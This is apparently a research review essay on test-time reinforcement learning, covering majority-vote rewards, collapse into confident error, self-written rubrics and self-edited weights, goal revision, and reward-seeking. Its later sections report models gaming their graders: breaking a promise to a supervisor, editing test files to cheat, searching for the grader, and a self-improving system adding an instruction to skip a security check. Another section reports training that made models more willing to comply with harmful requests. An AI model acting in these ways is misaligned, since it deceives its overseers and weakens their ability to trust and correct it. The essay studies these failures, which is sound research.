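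Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated the odds of such upsets. They model training as a race between the two leading answers. The leader's advantage tends to grow, but chance in the votes also moves it up and down, so early votes matter much more than later ones. In one of their simulations, the runner-up won 30% of the time. They also kept training on 1,792 questions where one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it on any of them.

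The predictions held up on three real models answering multiple-choice questions. They were made before training and were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards. But each answer was a single token with no reasoning before it, so the same calculation may not work for long mathematical solutions.

### How the trained model can beat its own votes

Zuo and colleagues found that TTRL did better than the original model's majority vote, by more than 20 points in one run. The main reason seems to be that all the problems share the same weights. If each problem trained on its own, TTRL could hardly do better than that vote.

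*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) measured how much a problem's own reward affects the model's answers to it. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, that reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the answers, and the rest came from updates for the other problems. In the first batch of one training run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

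This works because correct labels tend to move the weights in a common direction, while wrong labels mostly move them in unrelated directions. A hundred equal pushes in the same direction add up to 100 times one push, but a hundred in unrelated directions add up to only about 10 times one push. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true rewards. Randomly reversing up to 30% of them made the update smaller but left its direction intact, whereas reversing the same share by a rule based on response length ruined the direction.

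Repeated voting then adds to the gain, because the labels improve as the model does. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set became right about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would explain.

Some of the improvement has little to do with correct labels, though. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the training labels was correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. Part of the gain may again come from the model learning to finish its answers cleanly.

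The cancellation argument applies to TTRL only up to a point. Wilson and colleagues trained on 256 varied problems per update, and the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. They expect self-generated labels to fail when many problems share a misconception, or when the loop repeats the same problems until errors accumulate. TTRL made 80 passes over the 30 AIME problems. If a user brought a single hard problem, the loop would have no others to cancel its errors, and the simple one-problem model would describe it fairly well.

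### Collapse into confident error

Sharing weights can also do harm. When He and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Their most stable settings delayed this until about 1,000 steps. In runs of 600 updates each, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more.

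That is odd if errors cancel better in a larger and more varied set. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation, using a simplified model of *N* problems that each have two possible answers. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be the log-odds of the first answer on problem *i*, and let *F*(*z*<sub>i</sub>) be the average push from that problem's own votes. The push favours whichever answer is ahead and fades to nothing as the model becomes certain. On average,

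$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where η is the step size, λ is how strongly the shared weights affect each problem, and ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term settles each problem on its own favourite answer. The second moves every problem in the same direction, perhaps toward a favourite number or a particular format.

If different problems favour different answers, their shared push on the model starts near zero. A small imbalance can grow while the model is still undecided on most problems, and a large training set keeps it undecided for longer. In runs by He and colleagues, the loop visited each problem 600 times in a set of 32, but only about 37 times in a set of 512. With 32 problems, the model had time to settle on an answer to each one separately before a shared bias took over.

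In a small network, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction and brought it back by restoring that direction. But the theory was no better at predicting which runs would collapse than a rule that always predicted collapse. The theory is still the best account of the effect of training-set size. It is also compatible with the cancellation result, because Wilson and colleagues measured errors early in training, before a small shared bias would have had much time to grow.

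At the extreme, the model gives the same answer to everything. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that this policy earns the maximum reward, because identical answers always agree. This collapse can be hard to see in the text. In the cases that *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes, the model wrote largely normal reasoning and then put a consistent wrong answer in the box that the scoring program reads. Its performance on coding tests, which have no such box, hardly changed.

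Other self-generated rewards have different side effects. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of a response, the model wrote very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. When they rewarded low average uncertainty, the model repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

### What a rising average can hide

TTRL usually runs on small benchmarks, and He and colleagues found that training on 40 AMC problems didn't cause collapse. That result concerns average scores, which can rise while the model gets worse at many individual problems.

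Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem separately through training. Across two benchmarks, the three models they tested could already solve 44.5% of the problems, and training mostly made those answers more consistent. Performance got worse on another 21.6%, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before.

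The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, did worst. On MATH-500, it got worse at 53.8% of the problems and learned only 0.2% of them, even though its average score rose from 43.9 to 52.1. Qwen3-4B could already solve most of the problems, so it was nearly unaffected and got worse at 0.8%.

The "extinction window" is the early period when the correct answer can still win. Among the Llama problems that ended badly, the correct answer initially won about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training it won almost none, and problems that had got worse rarely recovered. This matches the one-problem model fairly well, although a correct answer that starts ahead and then loses must have lost because of chance or updates from other problems.

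Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL's gains are largely "an illusion of learning". That seems too harsh, because their count of learned problems leaves out those where a model went from being right fairly often to being right nearly always. That improvement would help a person who asks a question only once. But the model also gets worse on other problems, which the average doesn't show.

### Attempts to repair the vote

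Most proposed repairs try to get more information out of the same set of answers. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to try. Let *Y* be a sampled answer, *R*(*Y*) its true reward and *R*<sub>MV</sub> its reward under majority voting, and let *I* measure how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

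$$I\left(R(Y);\, R_{\mathrm{MV}}\right) \le I\left(R(Y);\, Y\right)$$

The vote can't contain more information about which answers are correct than the answers themselves do. According to the paper, it contains strictly less whenever the model gives both right and wrong answers. The loss is negligible if the vote reliably picks the right answer, because rewarding agreement with the vote is then the same as rewarding correctness. The theorem doesn't provide a way to recover the lost information without knowing the right answer.

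Their own method, DARE, gives every reasonably common answer some reward, with a bonus for answers that are less common but that the model gives with little uncertainty. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it beat TTRL by an average of about 2.6 points over five benchmarks. (The averages they print, 41.5 and 44.2, are both about two points higher than the individual scores imply, but the gap between them is about right.)

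Wang and colleagues are more explicit about what a better vote could fix. They separate two kinds of error. Sometimes an unlucky sample produces a majority that differs from the model's usual answer, and sometimes the usual answer is itself wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability ρ, the chance that a vote of *m* samples misses its usual answer is at most

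$$e^{-2m\left(\rho - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

The chance that a majority vote misses the model's usual answer shrinks quickly as the number of sampled answers, *m*, grows, but this helps only if the usual answer is right. If a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 15 answers is wrong about 79% of the time, and a vote of 65 about 95%. Without outside information, a confident wrong majority generally looks the same as a confident right one. The method therefore targets only unlucky samples, where the vote misses the usual answer. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

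*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) presents a method designed to recover correct answers that are in the minority. It links responses that reach the same answer, and strengthens the links when their reasoning is similar and the model was confident in writing them. A small group with strong links can then outweigh a larger one. With 8 correct responses and 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links would have to be about 3.3 times as strong, which similarity alone rarely achieves. Confidence lowers that threshold when the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, and raises it in the opposite case.

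Mehrish and Vascon compared the methods on 42 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and ran each three times. CoRE improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, and the plain vote by 20.4. CoRE also reached the plain vote's final accuracy in roughly a third to a half as many steps. But with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GPQA, CoRE scored 23.6 and the plain vote scored 27.6. CoRE's average advantage of 1.3 points suggests that the plain vote already provided most of the benefit, or that the answers don't contain the information needed to correct the remaining errors.

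Other repairs have had similar results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCOPE, which gives more weight to responses when the model is confident in their reasoning steps. In a later comparison by Lin and colleagues, its average score was higher than TTRL's on two models and slightly lower on a third. Lin and colleagues' own method, TTRL-Guard, reduces or skips updates on problems where the model seems to be settling on a wrong answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, it cut the share of problems on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

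Training the model to check its own answers doesn't necessarily help either. *TRUER* (2026) notes that some methods train this checker on the majority answers, so it can learn any mistakes in them. An external verifier would avoid this problem.

### Refusals and mathematics together

A deployed chatbot would receive more than mathematics problems. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on AMC problems mixed with harmful requests. They used five small models and three sets of requests, and measured how often each model complied with similar requests it hadn't trained on.

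They conclude that the updates strengthen whichever behaviour is already more common. Qwen2.5-1.5B's compliance fell from 36% to 2% on a set of requests it had mostly refused, and rose from 82% to 94% on a set it had mostly complied with.

The evidence is much stronger for refusal than for compliance. Compliance started well above half in only two other cases. In one it barely moved, from 90% to 88%, and in the other, with Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 74% to zero. Khattar and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the way the program identifies an answer, which is by comparing the ends of the responses. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win the vote even when most responses comply. The loop strengthens the largest group of matching endings, which may not be the model's usual behaviour.

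When the researchers replaced the harmful requests in training with 50 ordinary instructions, all three models they report also became more willing to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions taught them to follow even those they should have refused. Training on mathematics alone had little effect on compliance in most cases.

Mixing in harmful requests also reduced the gains in mathematics, even though the models trained for longer so that they saw as many AMC problems as before. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 24.0% to 37.7% on AMC when it trained on mathematics alone, but reached only 32.3% to 36.0% with harmful requests included. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 22.0% to 31.5% on mathematics alone, but ended below its starting score with each of the three mixtures. In the training logs, some models had begun to reuse stock phrases across unrelated problems,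 and one frequently gave 0 as its answer.

These were small models, and requests of this kind made up over a third of the prompts, probably far more than most services receive. Still, the experiment shows that updates from one subject also affect how the model responds on others.

### Is agreement about the world at all?

TTRL makes the same updates whether or not the majority answer is correct, so in one sense self-agreement is an objective only about the model's outputs. A proof checker's verdict, by contrast, depends on whether the proof is valid.

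One could reply that agreement is still good evidence. If several people work out a sum separately and get the same result, it is probably correct, since they are unlikely to make the same mistake. This argument applies especially well to mathematics, because the answer to a competition problem follows from the problem itself, so a model that knows enough can find it by reasoning alone. TTRL's gains on mathematics show that its votes do carry information about which answers are correct.

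The argument is weaker for questions about facts the model can't know. Sixty-four guesses at tomorrow's temperature in Oslo contain no more information about the weather than the model already had, and training on the most common guess would only make the model more confident in that guess. For a request the model should refuse, the vote isn't even an attempt to find a correct answer.

Even in mathematics, rewarding a model for agreement among its answers makes that agreement much weaker evidence that they are correct. TTRL's samples are not independent to begin with, because they all come from one set of weights, and each update makes them more alike. In the example at the start of this section, 93% of the model's answers agree on a wrong answer by the third round.

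## How much of its objective does the model choose?

TTRL calculates rewards from the model's own answers, but Zuo and colleagues, not the model, decided to reward agreement among those answers. Similarly, a teacher who lets pupils mark each other's tests still decides what the test covers and whether the marks count.

A model could have more control than this. It could judge its own answers, or write the criteria for judging them. It could choose the problems it trains on, or how an update changes its weights. At least in principle, it could revise what the training is meant to achieve. Only this last step would amount to choosing an objective, and there is much less evidence for it than for the others.

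### A fixed rule applied to the model's answers

Researchers wrote TTRL's reward rule, and the model can vary only its answers. Those answers can change which label wins the vote, but they cannot make TTRL reward an answer for being short, or reward a correct answer that is in the minority.

Working examples of this arrangement are plentiful. Repairs such as DARE and CoRE change the formula, but people still write it.

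### The model as judge and author of the rubric

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it works badly for medical advice, where two responses may recommend the same treatment but differ in their warnings. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the vote with a rubric, a list of criteria that the model writes for each question and revises during training.

SERPO uses three copies of the deployed model. The actor answers the questions, and only its weights change. A frozen copy writes the rubric's criteria, and another frozen copy judges whether each response meets them. After each round, the program stores one response that the current rubric ranks as good, one as middling and one as bad. From time to time, the rubric writer compares the stored responses and proposes new criteria that might explain the differences.

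The program then calculates how useful each criterion is:

$$d = 4\,\mathrm{Var}(z) \times \max\left(0, \frac{C - D}{P}\right)$$

*z* stands for the scores the criterion gives the stored responses. *P* is the number of pairs compared, *C* the number the criterion ranks in the stored order, and *D* the number it ranks in reverse. A criterion that scores the good response 0.9, the middling one 0.6 and the bad one 0.2 has a usefulness of about 0.33. One that scores all three 0.9 gets 0, and so does one that reverses the order. Useful criteria count for more in the actor's reward, and the program drops criteria that stay near the bottom for three rounds.

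The stored order comes from earlier versions of the rubric, so whether a new criterion is kept depends largely on how well it agrees with the existing ones. SERPO therefore still relies on agreement, but among criteria rather than answers.

In the published tests, training with self-written rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, from 32.3 to 49.8 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 44.7 to 65.3. GPT-5.1 graded the responses using official rubrics that the models never saw during training. For the smaller model, voting on whole responses reached 34.3, and voting on the individual claims within them reached 43.7. Training with a larger outside judge and the official rubric reached 56.1, so the self-written rubrics achieved about three quarters of that gain. The models had trained on the same questions 30 times, but they also improved a little on medical benchmarks they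 hadn't trained on.

The rubric writer and the judge were frozen copies of the original model, so the actor could affect the standard only through the responses it supplied for comparison. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 49.8 to 43.2 when Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained the judge, and to 43.8 when they trained the rubric writer. They take this as support for keeping the standard fixed.

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether almost any reward would help a model in ordinary training, before deployment. A model rewarded only by its own rubrics got steadily better at reasoning, while a model given random rewards did not improve and at times got suddenly worse.

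### SEAL and the choice of training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model choose its own training data and settings. Their system, SEAL, prompts the model with new material to write a "self-edit", a text that specifies how to update the model's weights. For some tasks the self-edit contains new training examples, and for others it contains instructions for transforming existing examples, plus settings such as the learning rate.

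Training has two loops. The inner loop carries out the self-edit by ordinary fine-tuning, which turns weights θ into new weights θ′. The outer loop tests the updated model and rewards the self-edit:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model with weights } \theta' \text{ does better on the test than with } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The outer loop then trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones. Zweiger and colleagues found GRPO unstable for this, so they used a simpler method that samples several self-edits, keeps those that worked and fine-tunes the model on them. The samples have to be fresh each time, because a self-edit that helps the current model may not help a later version with different weights.

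In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn the contents of short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and then answer questions about them without seeing them. Its self-edits were lists of facts that follow from the passage. The outer loop ran for two rounds of 50 passages and reinforced the best of five self-edits for each passage. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly afterwards.

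| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The main result is the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Nearly half of that gain came from simply training on implications the model wrote itself, and the rest came from learning to write better ones. The training data the finished model wrote was at least as useful as data written by GPT-4.1, a far larger model.

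The other experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a model with one billion weights. In each self-edit, the model chose among rotations, flips and other ways of creating more examples, and set the learning rate and the number of training passes. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test was small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, so these percentages represent 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that a hand-designed set-up could solve.

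In both experiments the model decided what to study, but the outer reward came from tests that researchers supplied. The SQuAD passages came with questions and reference answers, and each ARC puzzle came with its solution. Zweiger and colleagues regard this as a limitation, because most text doesn't come with questions. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That would give the model much more control, because it could then raise its reward by writing easier questions.

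SEAL isn't ready for continuous use. The model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it made more self-edits. Testing each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required fine-tuning and evaluating a model.

### Practice problems written during use

SEAL learned to write self-edits on training tasks and then applied the skill to new ones. In *TTCS*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) let a model write practice problems while it worked on the questions it had to answer. They start with two copies of a model and train both. A question writer turns each test question into variants, and a solver trains on the originals and the variants by majority vote. If a share *s* of the solver's answers to a variant agree, the writer's reward, before penalties for copying and repetition, is

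$$R = \left(4s(1-s)\right)^{1.2}$$

This is 1 when half the answers agree and about 0.29 when 90% do, so the writer learns to produce problems that the solver finds neither too easy nor too hard. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.3 to 41.5, compared with 36.6 for plain TTRL. Training the writer mattered more than its size. On three of the benchmarks, a frozen writer with 14 billion weights gave about half as much improvement over TTRL as the trained writer did.

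The practice problems were uneven. One test question concerned a product over the 13th roots of unity, which are the complex numbers whose 13th power is 1. By the tenth round, one variant was to find the sum of those roots, which is zero. By the fifteenth, the task was to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers whose squares add up to 2025. The earlier variant is trivial and the later one has little to do with the original question, though Yang and colleagues present the change as growing sophistication.

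The solver in TTCS still gets its rewards from votes. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) avoids voting by having the model write programming problems, each with a reference program and test inputs. Running the reference program gives the expected outputs, and the solver earns a reward of 1 only if its own program passes all the tests. Nothing in training checks answers to the original problem. Accuracy on 28 difficult competition problems still rose by 35 percentage points, but there was almost no gain on the nine problems that the original model had solved at most 10% of the time.

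Running the programs is a firmer check than a vote because the computer that runs them is outside the model. But it checks only whether two programs behave alike, and the model wrote the one used as the answer key. The question writer's reward is again a fixed formula that favours problems of medium difficulty. Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that the writer can drift toward problems that exploit this formula without helping on the target. It would then still be optimizing the reward its designers gave it, but failing to serve their purpose.

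### Control over the update itself

The experiment The Rio Times described, in which a model edited its own weights, goes further. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked all gradient-based training and gave the model a programming session with access to its weights. The model decided which weights to change, which practice problems to test the change on, and whether to submit the result. In the first eight sessions where the edit was checked on a separate set of problems before submission, the model withdrew five times. Smaller models in the same family did badly with the same tools. The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

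Researchers set the goal, but the model had a great deal of freedom in how to pursue it. They asked for an edit that would recover answers lost to the model's most common failures without lowering accuracy, and they graded the practice problems against reference solutions.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) let a model choose the training algorithm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided when to rewrite the code around another model, gpt-oss-120b, and when to train that model's weights. On a test of classifying Chinese criminal cases, Claude changed the code until accuracy stalled at 50.0%, then picked a reinforcement learning algorithm that raised accuracy to 70.1%. The measured gain is probably too large, because gpt-oss-120b appears to have been scored during training on the same test cases used for the final measurement. People supplied the task and the verifier, and Claude chose how to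 train another model rather than itself.

### When the score comes from outside

Other systems train during use on a score that the model doesn't produce at all. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which runs reinforcement learning on a single scientific or engineering problem. The reward is 1 divided by the running time when the task is to write a fast program, and 1 divided by the error when the task is to analyse data from single cells. The method set new records on almost every problem the researchers tried, but it took 25,600 attempts per problem, according to *HarnessTTT* (2026).

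*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) writes this kind of reward as

$$R = V_d(C)$$

where *C* is a candidate solution and *V*<sub>d</sub> is the verifier for task *d*. The model's weights don't appear in the formula. An answer can win a TTRL vote because earlier updates made it more common, but a slow program stays slow however often the model writes it.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, trains on many variants of each of the hardest problems it has to solve, and a separate proof checker accepts or rejects every proof. Yang and colleagues note that AlphaProof relies mainly on stronger language models to write the practice material. A poor variant wastes training time, but it can't make the checker accept an invalid proof.

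An external score can still be a poor measure, since a program might, for example, get a low running time by interfering with the timer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning during use is most reliable when the reward stays correlated with correctness, which is generally easier with an external verifier. However, using an external verifier does not change who chose the objective, and people chose it for both TTT-Discover and TTRL.

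### Revising the aim itself

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that agents that keep learning after release might come to revise their own goals, a process it calls reflective goal-formation. The argument starts from the observation that working toward a goal often means asking whether some smaller goal is worth pursuing. An agent that is good at its job will therefore probably have learned to question goals of some kind.

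They suggest four things that might extend this questioning to an agent's most general goals. Its goals may conflict, for example when being helpful would require being dishonest. Its developers may ask it to reflect, and Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will endorse its values after careful reflection. The agent may face situations where human preferences give no clear guidance. Or its picture of the world may change. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, came to believe that there is no sharp boundary between one's future self and other people, and concluded that it makes little sense to care greatly about the one and not at all about the others.

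The result might be what Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People who move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism do something like this. A chatbot without memory loses such a conclusion when the chat ends. An agent that learns continually could save it in its notes or its weights, and if many copies share a memory, the conclusion could spread to all of them.

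The authors have doubts about much of this. They say that several researchers disagree with them about what would trigger value systematization, and they find it less obvious that an agent would question its highest-level goals than its smaller ones. Developers might build agents that don't question their instructions, or train a character so firmly that reflection never overrides it. Some revision might also be desirable, since people sometimes improve their values by thinking about them.

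The post offers an argument but no experiment, and some of its steps have better evidence than others. There is fairly good evidence that a saved change can last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Misleading test tasks led the system to add an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean ones. However, the system made this change because of corrupted feedback, not because it had reasoned about its goals and decided to change them.

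TTRL would be a poor way to preserve the results of reflection. Its loop strengthens whatever text accompanies the winning answers, so a conclusion about values would last only if it tended to appear in solutions that won the vote. Written memory is much more direct and doesn't require changing the weights. The argument therefore applies better to agents that keep notes over months of varied work than to a model training on mathematics problems.

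If a system did revise its own standards, its scores would also become hard to interpret. Pu and colleagues point out that a higher score may then mean only that the measure has changed. This gives developers a practical reason to prevent the model from changing the standard, and experiments so far offer some support for this. Training the question writer improved results in TTCS, whereas training the judge made them worse in SERPO.

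## Does the update loop give the model goals that reach beyond the task?

TTRL is designed to reward agreement among one round of answers to one problem. A model trained this way could still develop wider goals, such as winning later votes, attracting easier questions or protecting its weights from further change. Plain TTRL doesn't directly reward any of these, and nobody appears to have reported them in a TTRL run. The reasons for concern come from other learning systems, some of which learned to influence their own future inputs even though their designers had tried to prevent it.

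### A test for agents

A program can be an optimizer without being an agent, because it can search for good weight settings without affecting anything else. An agent picks actions because of what they will do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea testable by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way.

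Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square the other 10%. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time, and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left. A rock can also produce a definite result, such as blocking a pipe it happens to fit, but it won't adapt if someone widens the pipe.

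The test can also separate an agent's goals from its means of reaching them. A mouse will change its choice if the ice becomes slippery enough. But if finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

Whether a system is an agent can depend on whether the process that created it counts as part of the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, but the policy together with its training process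 is.

The verdict on frozen policies is less clear for language models, because they can read about a change. If a user tells a frozen coding model that the usual delete command now only archives files, the model will probably choose another command, adapting to a new effect of its actions with no change to its weights. The table applies the test to three kinds of system.

| System | Weights alone | With the training process | What the training adapts to during use |
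|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Only for changes it can read about | Agent, though the training has stopped | Nothing |
| Model rewarded for self-agreement | Same | Agent, but only with respect to its score | Changes in how the program scores answers |
| Model rewarded for real outcomes | Same | Agent with respect to those outcomes | Changes in what its actions bring about |

Suppose engineers use a TTRL system for a calculation, and their bridges fall down because the majority answer is wrong. The loop will keep training the model toward that answer, because falling bridges don't affect the vote. If a programmer changed the rule to reward rare answers, the loop would train the model toward rare answers instead. The loop passes the test, but the score is the only part of the world it responds to. By contrast, if programmers began rejecting long edits from Cursor's Composer, retraining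 would push later versions toward shorter ones.

If we count the training process when judging whether something is an agent, almost any useful device qualifies, including a thermostat, so qualifying is little evidence of risk by itself. An update loop is different because its training process is still running. An ordinary model adapts to a changed world only when its developers notice the change and retrain it, while a loop rewarded for outcomes could adapt before anyone noticed.

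Examining a system's parts separately can hide what they do together. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will earn and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get a high rating from the critic. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent implies that nothing is trying to influence the world, but the actor and critic together plainly are. Someone who examined TTRL's network and its update code separately could make a similar mistake.

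### Being changed by reward and wanting it

Reinforcement learning makes a model do more of whatever earned reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this does not imply that reward becomes the model's goal. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can get only one of them.

A person might train a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to success, probably ones for recognizing rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it has no particular reason to press the button, because thoughts about the button have never led to reward. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

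Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this need not make the model aim for reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, and people mostly don't make that their aim. Selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

In a comment on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that once a model understands its situation, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour that motive over time. Steve Byrnes answered that a model might become attached to the task early on, while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid experiences that would change its aims. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when task and reward always differ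 slightly. For example, a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by thinking about what the rater will like.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have developed the selection argument into the behavioral selection model. In their model, a motivation gains influence over an AI system to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to preserve it. An AI system can do well by this standard if it wants reward, if it wants something else and treats reward as a means to it, or if it has a mix of narrower motives that happens to score well. Selection alone therefore doesn't determine which of these motivations the system will have.

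TTRL has the constant gaps that Finnveden described. If most attempts at a problem give the wrong answer, 12, an attempt that works out the right answer, 15, gets no reward. A model could get more reward by predicting the answer its other attempts are likely to give. But the failures that researchers have reported can occur without any such motive. For example, a model could collapse into giving the same answer to every problem without knowing what the reward is.

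Training can strengthen reasoning about the vote only if the model already produces some. In 2022 Turner argued that systems would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. Turner has since withdrawn that argument, because language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't turn them into reward optimizers. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead a model by stages toward rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials, which gives the prediction some support.

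Turner's account of what reward does applies to the outer training algorithm, which leaves a gap in the argument. A network may learn a learning algorithm of its own, as in the RL² experiment, and this inner algorithm might aim at reward directly.

### Do language models reason about how they are scored?

There is now fairly good evidence that some of them do, and that it affects their choices. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

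They took two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI acting on them, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. Write *p*<sub>G</sub> for the share of answers that used the style when the documents said the grader preferred it, and *p*<sub>D</sub> for the share when they said the leadership did. The measure was

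$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_G}{1 - p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1 - p_D}$$

Using odds instead of percentages keeps the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare. A positive result means the model sided with the grader. The experiment is close to Kenton and colleagues' test because it changes what the model believes its actions will lead to and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

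Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents.

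The clearest result came from a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then faced a task it could finish only by using it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

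In another test, models trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files shifted further toward the grader's preferred style. The average shift grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably.

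OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) examined o3's written reasoning. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as guessing whether hidden tests will catch a shortcut. Metagaming became more common during o3's training, even in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also began searching its working environment for a grader. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* records an objection that it isn't clear what counts as the story of an artificial task. The objection to the definition is fair, but it matters less for Højmark and colleagues' experiment, which measured actions.

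Such thoughts can appear early enough for later training to strengthen them. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that was reasoning explicitly about reward when it was just entering alignment training. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Thinking about the grader apparently helped the model score well, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

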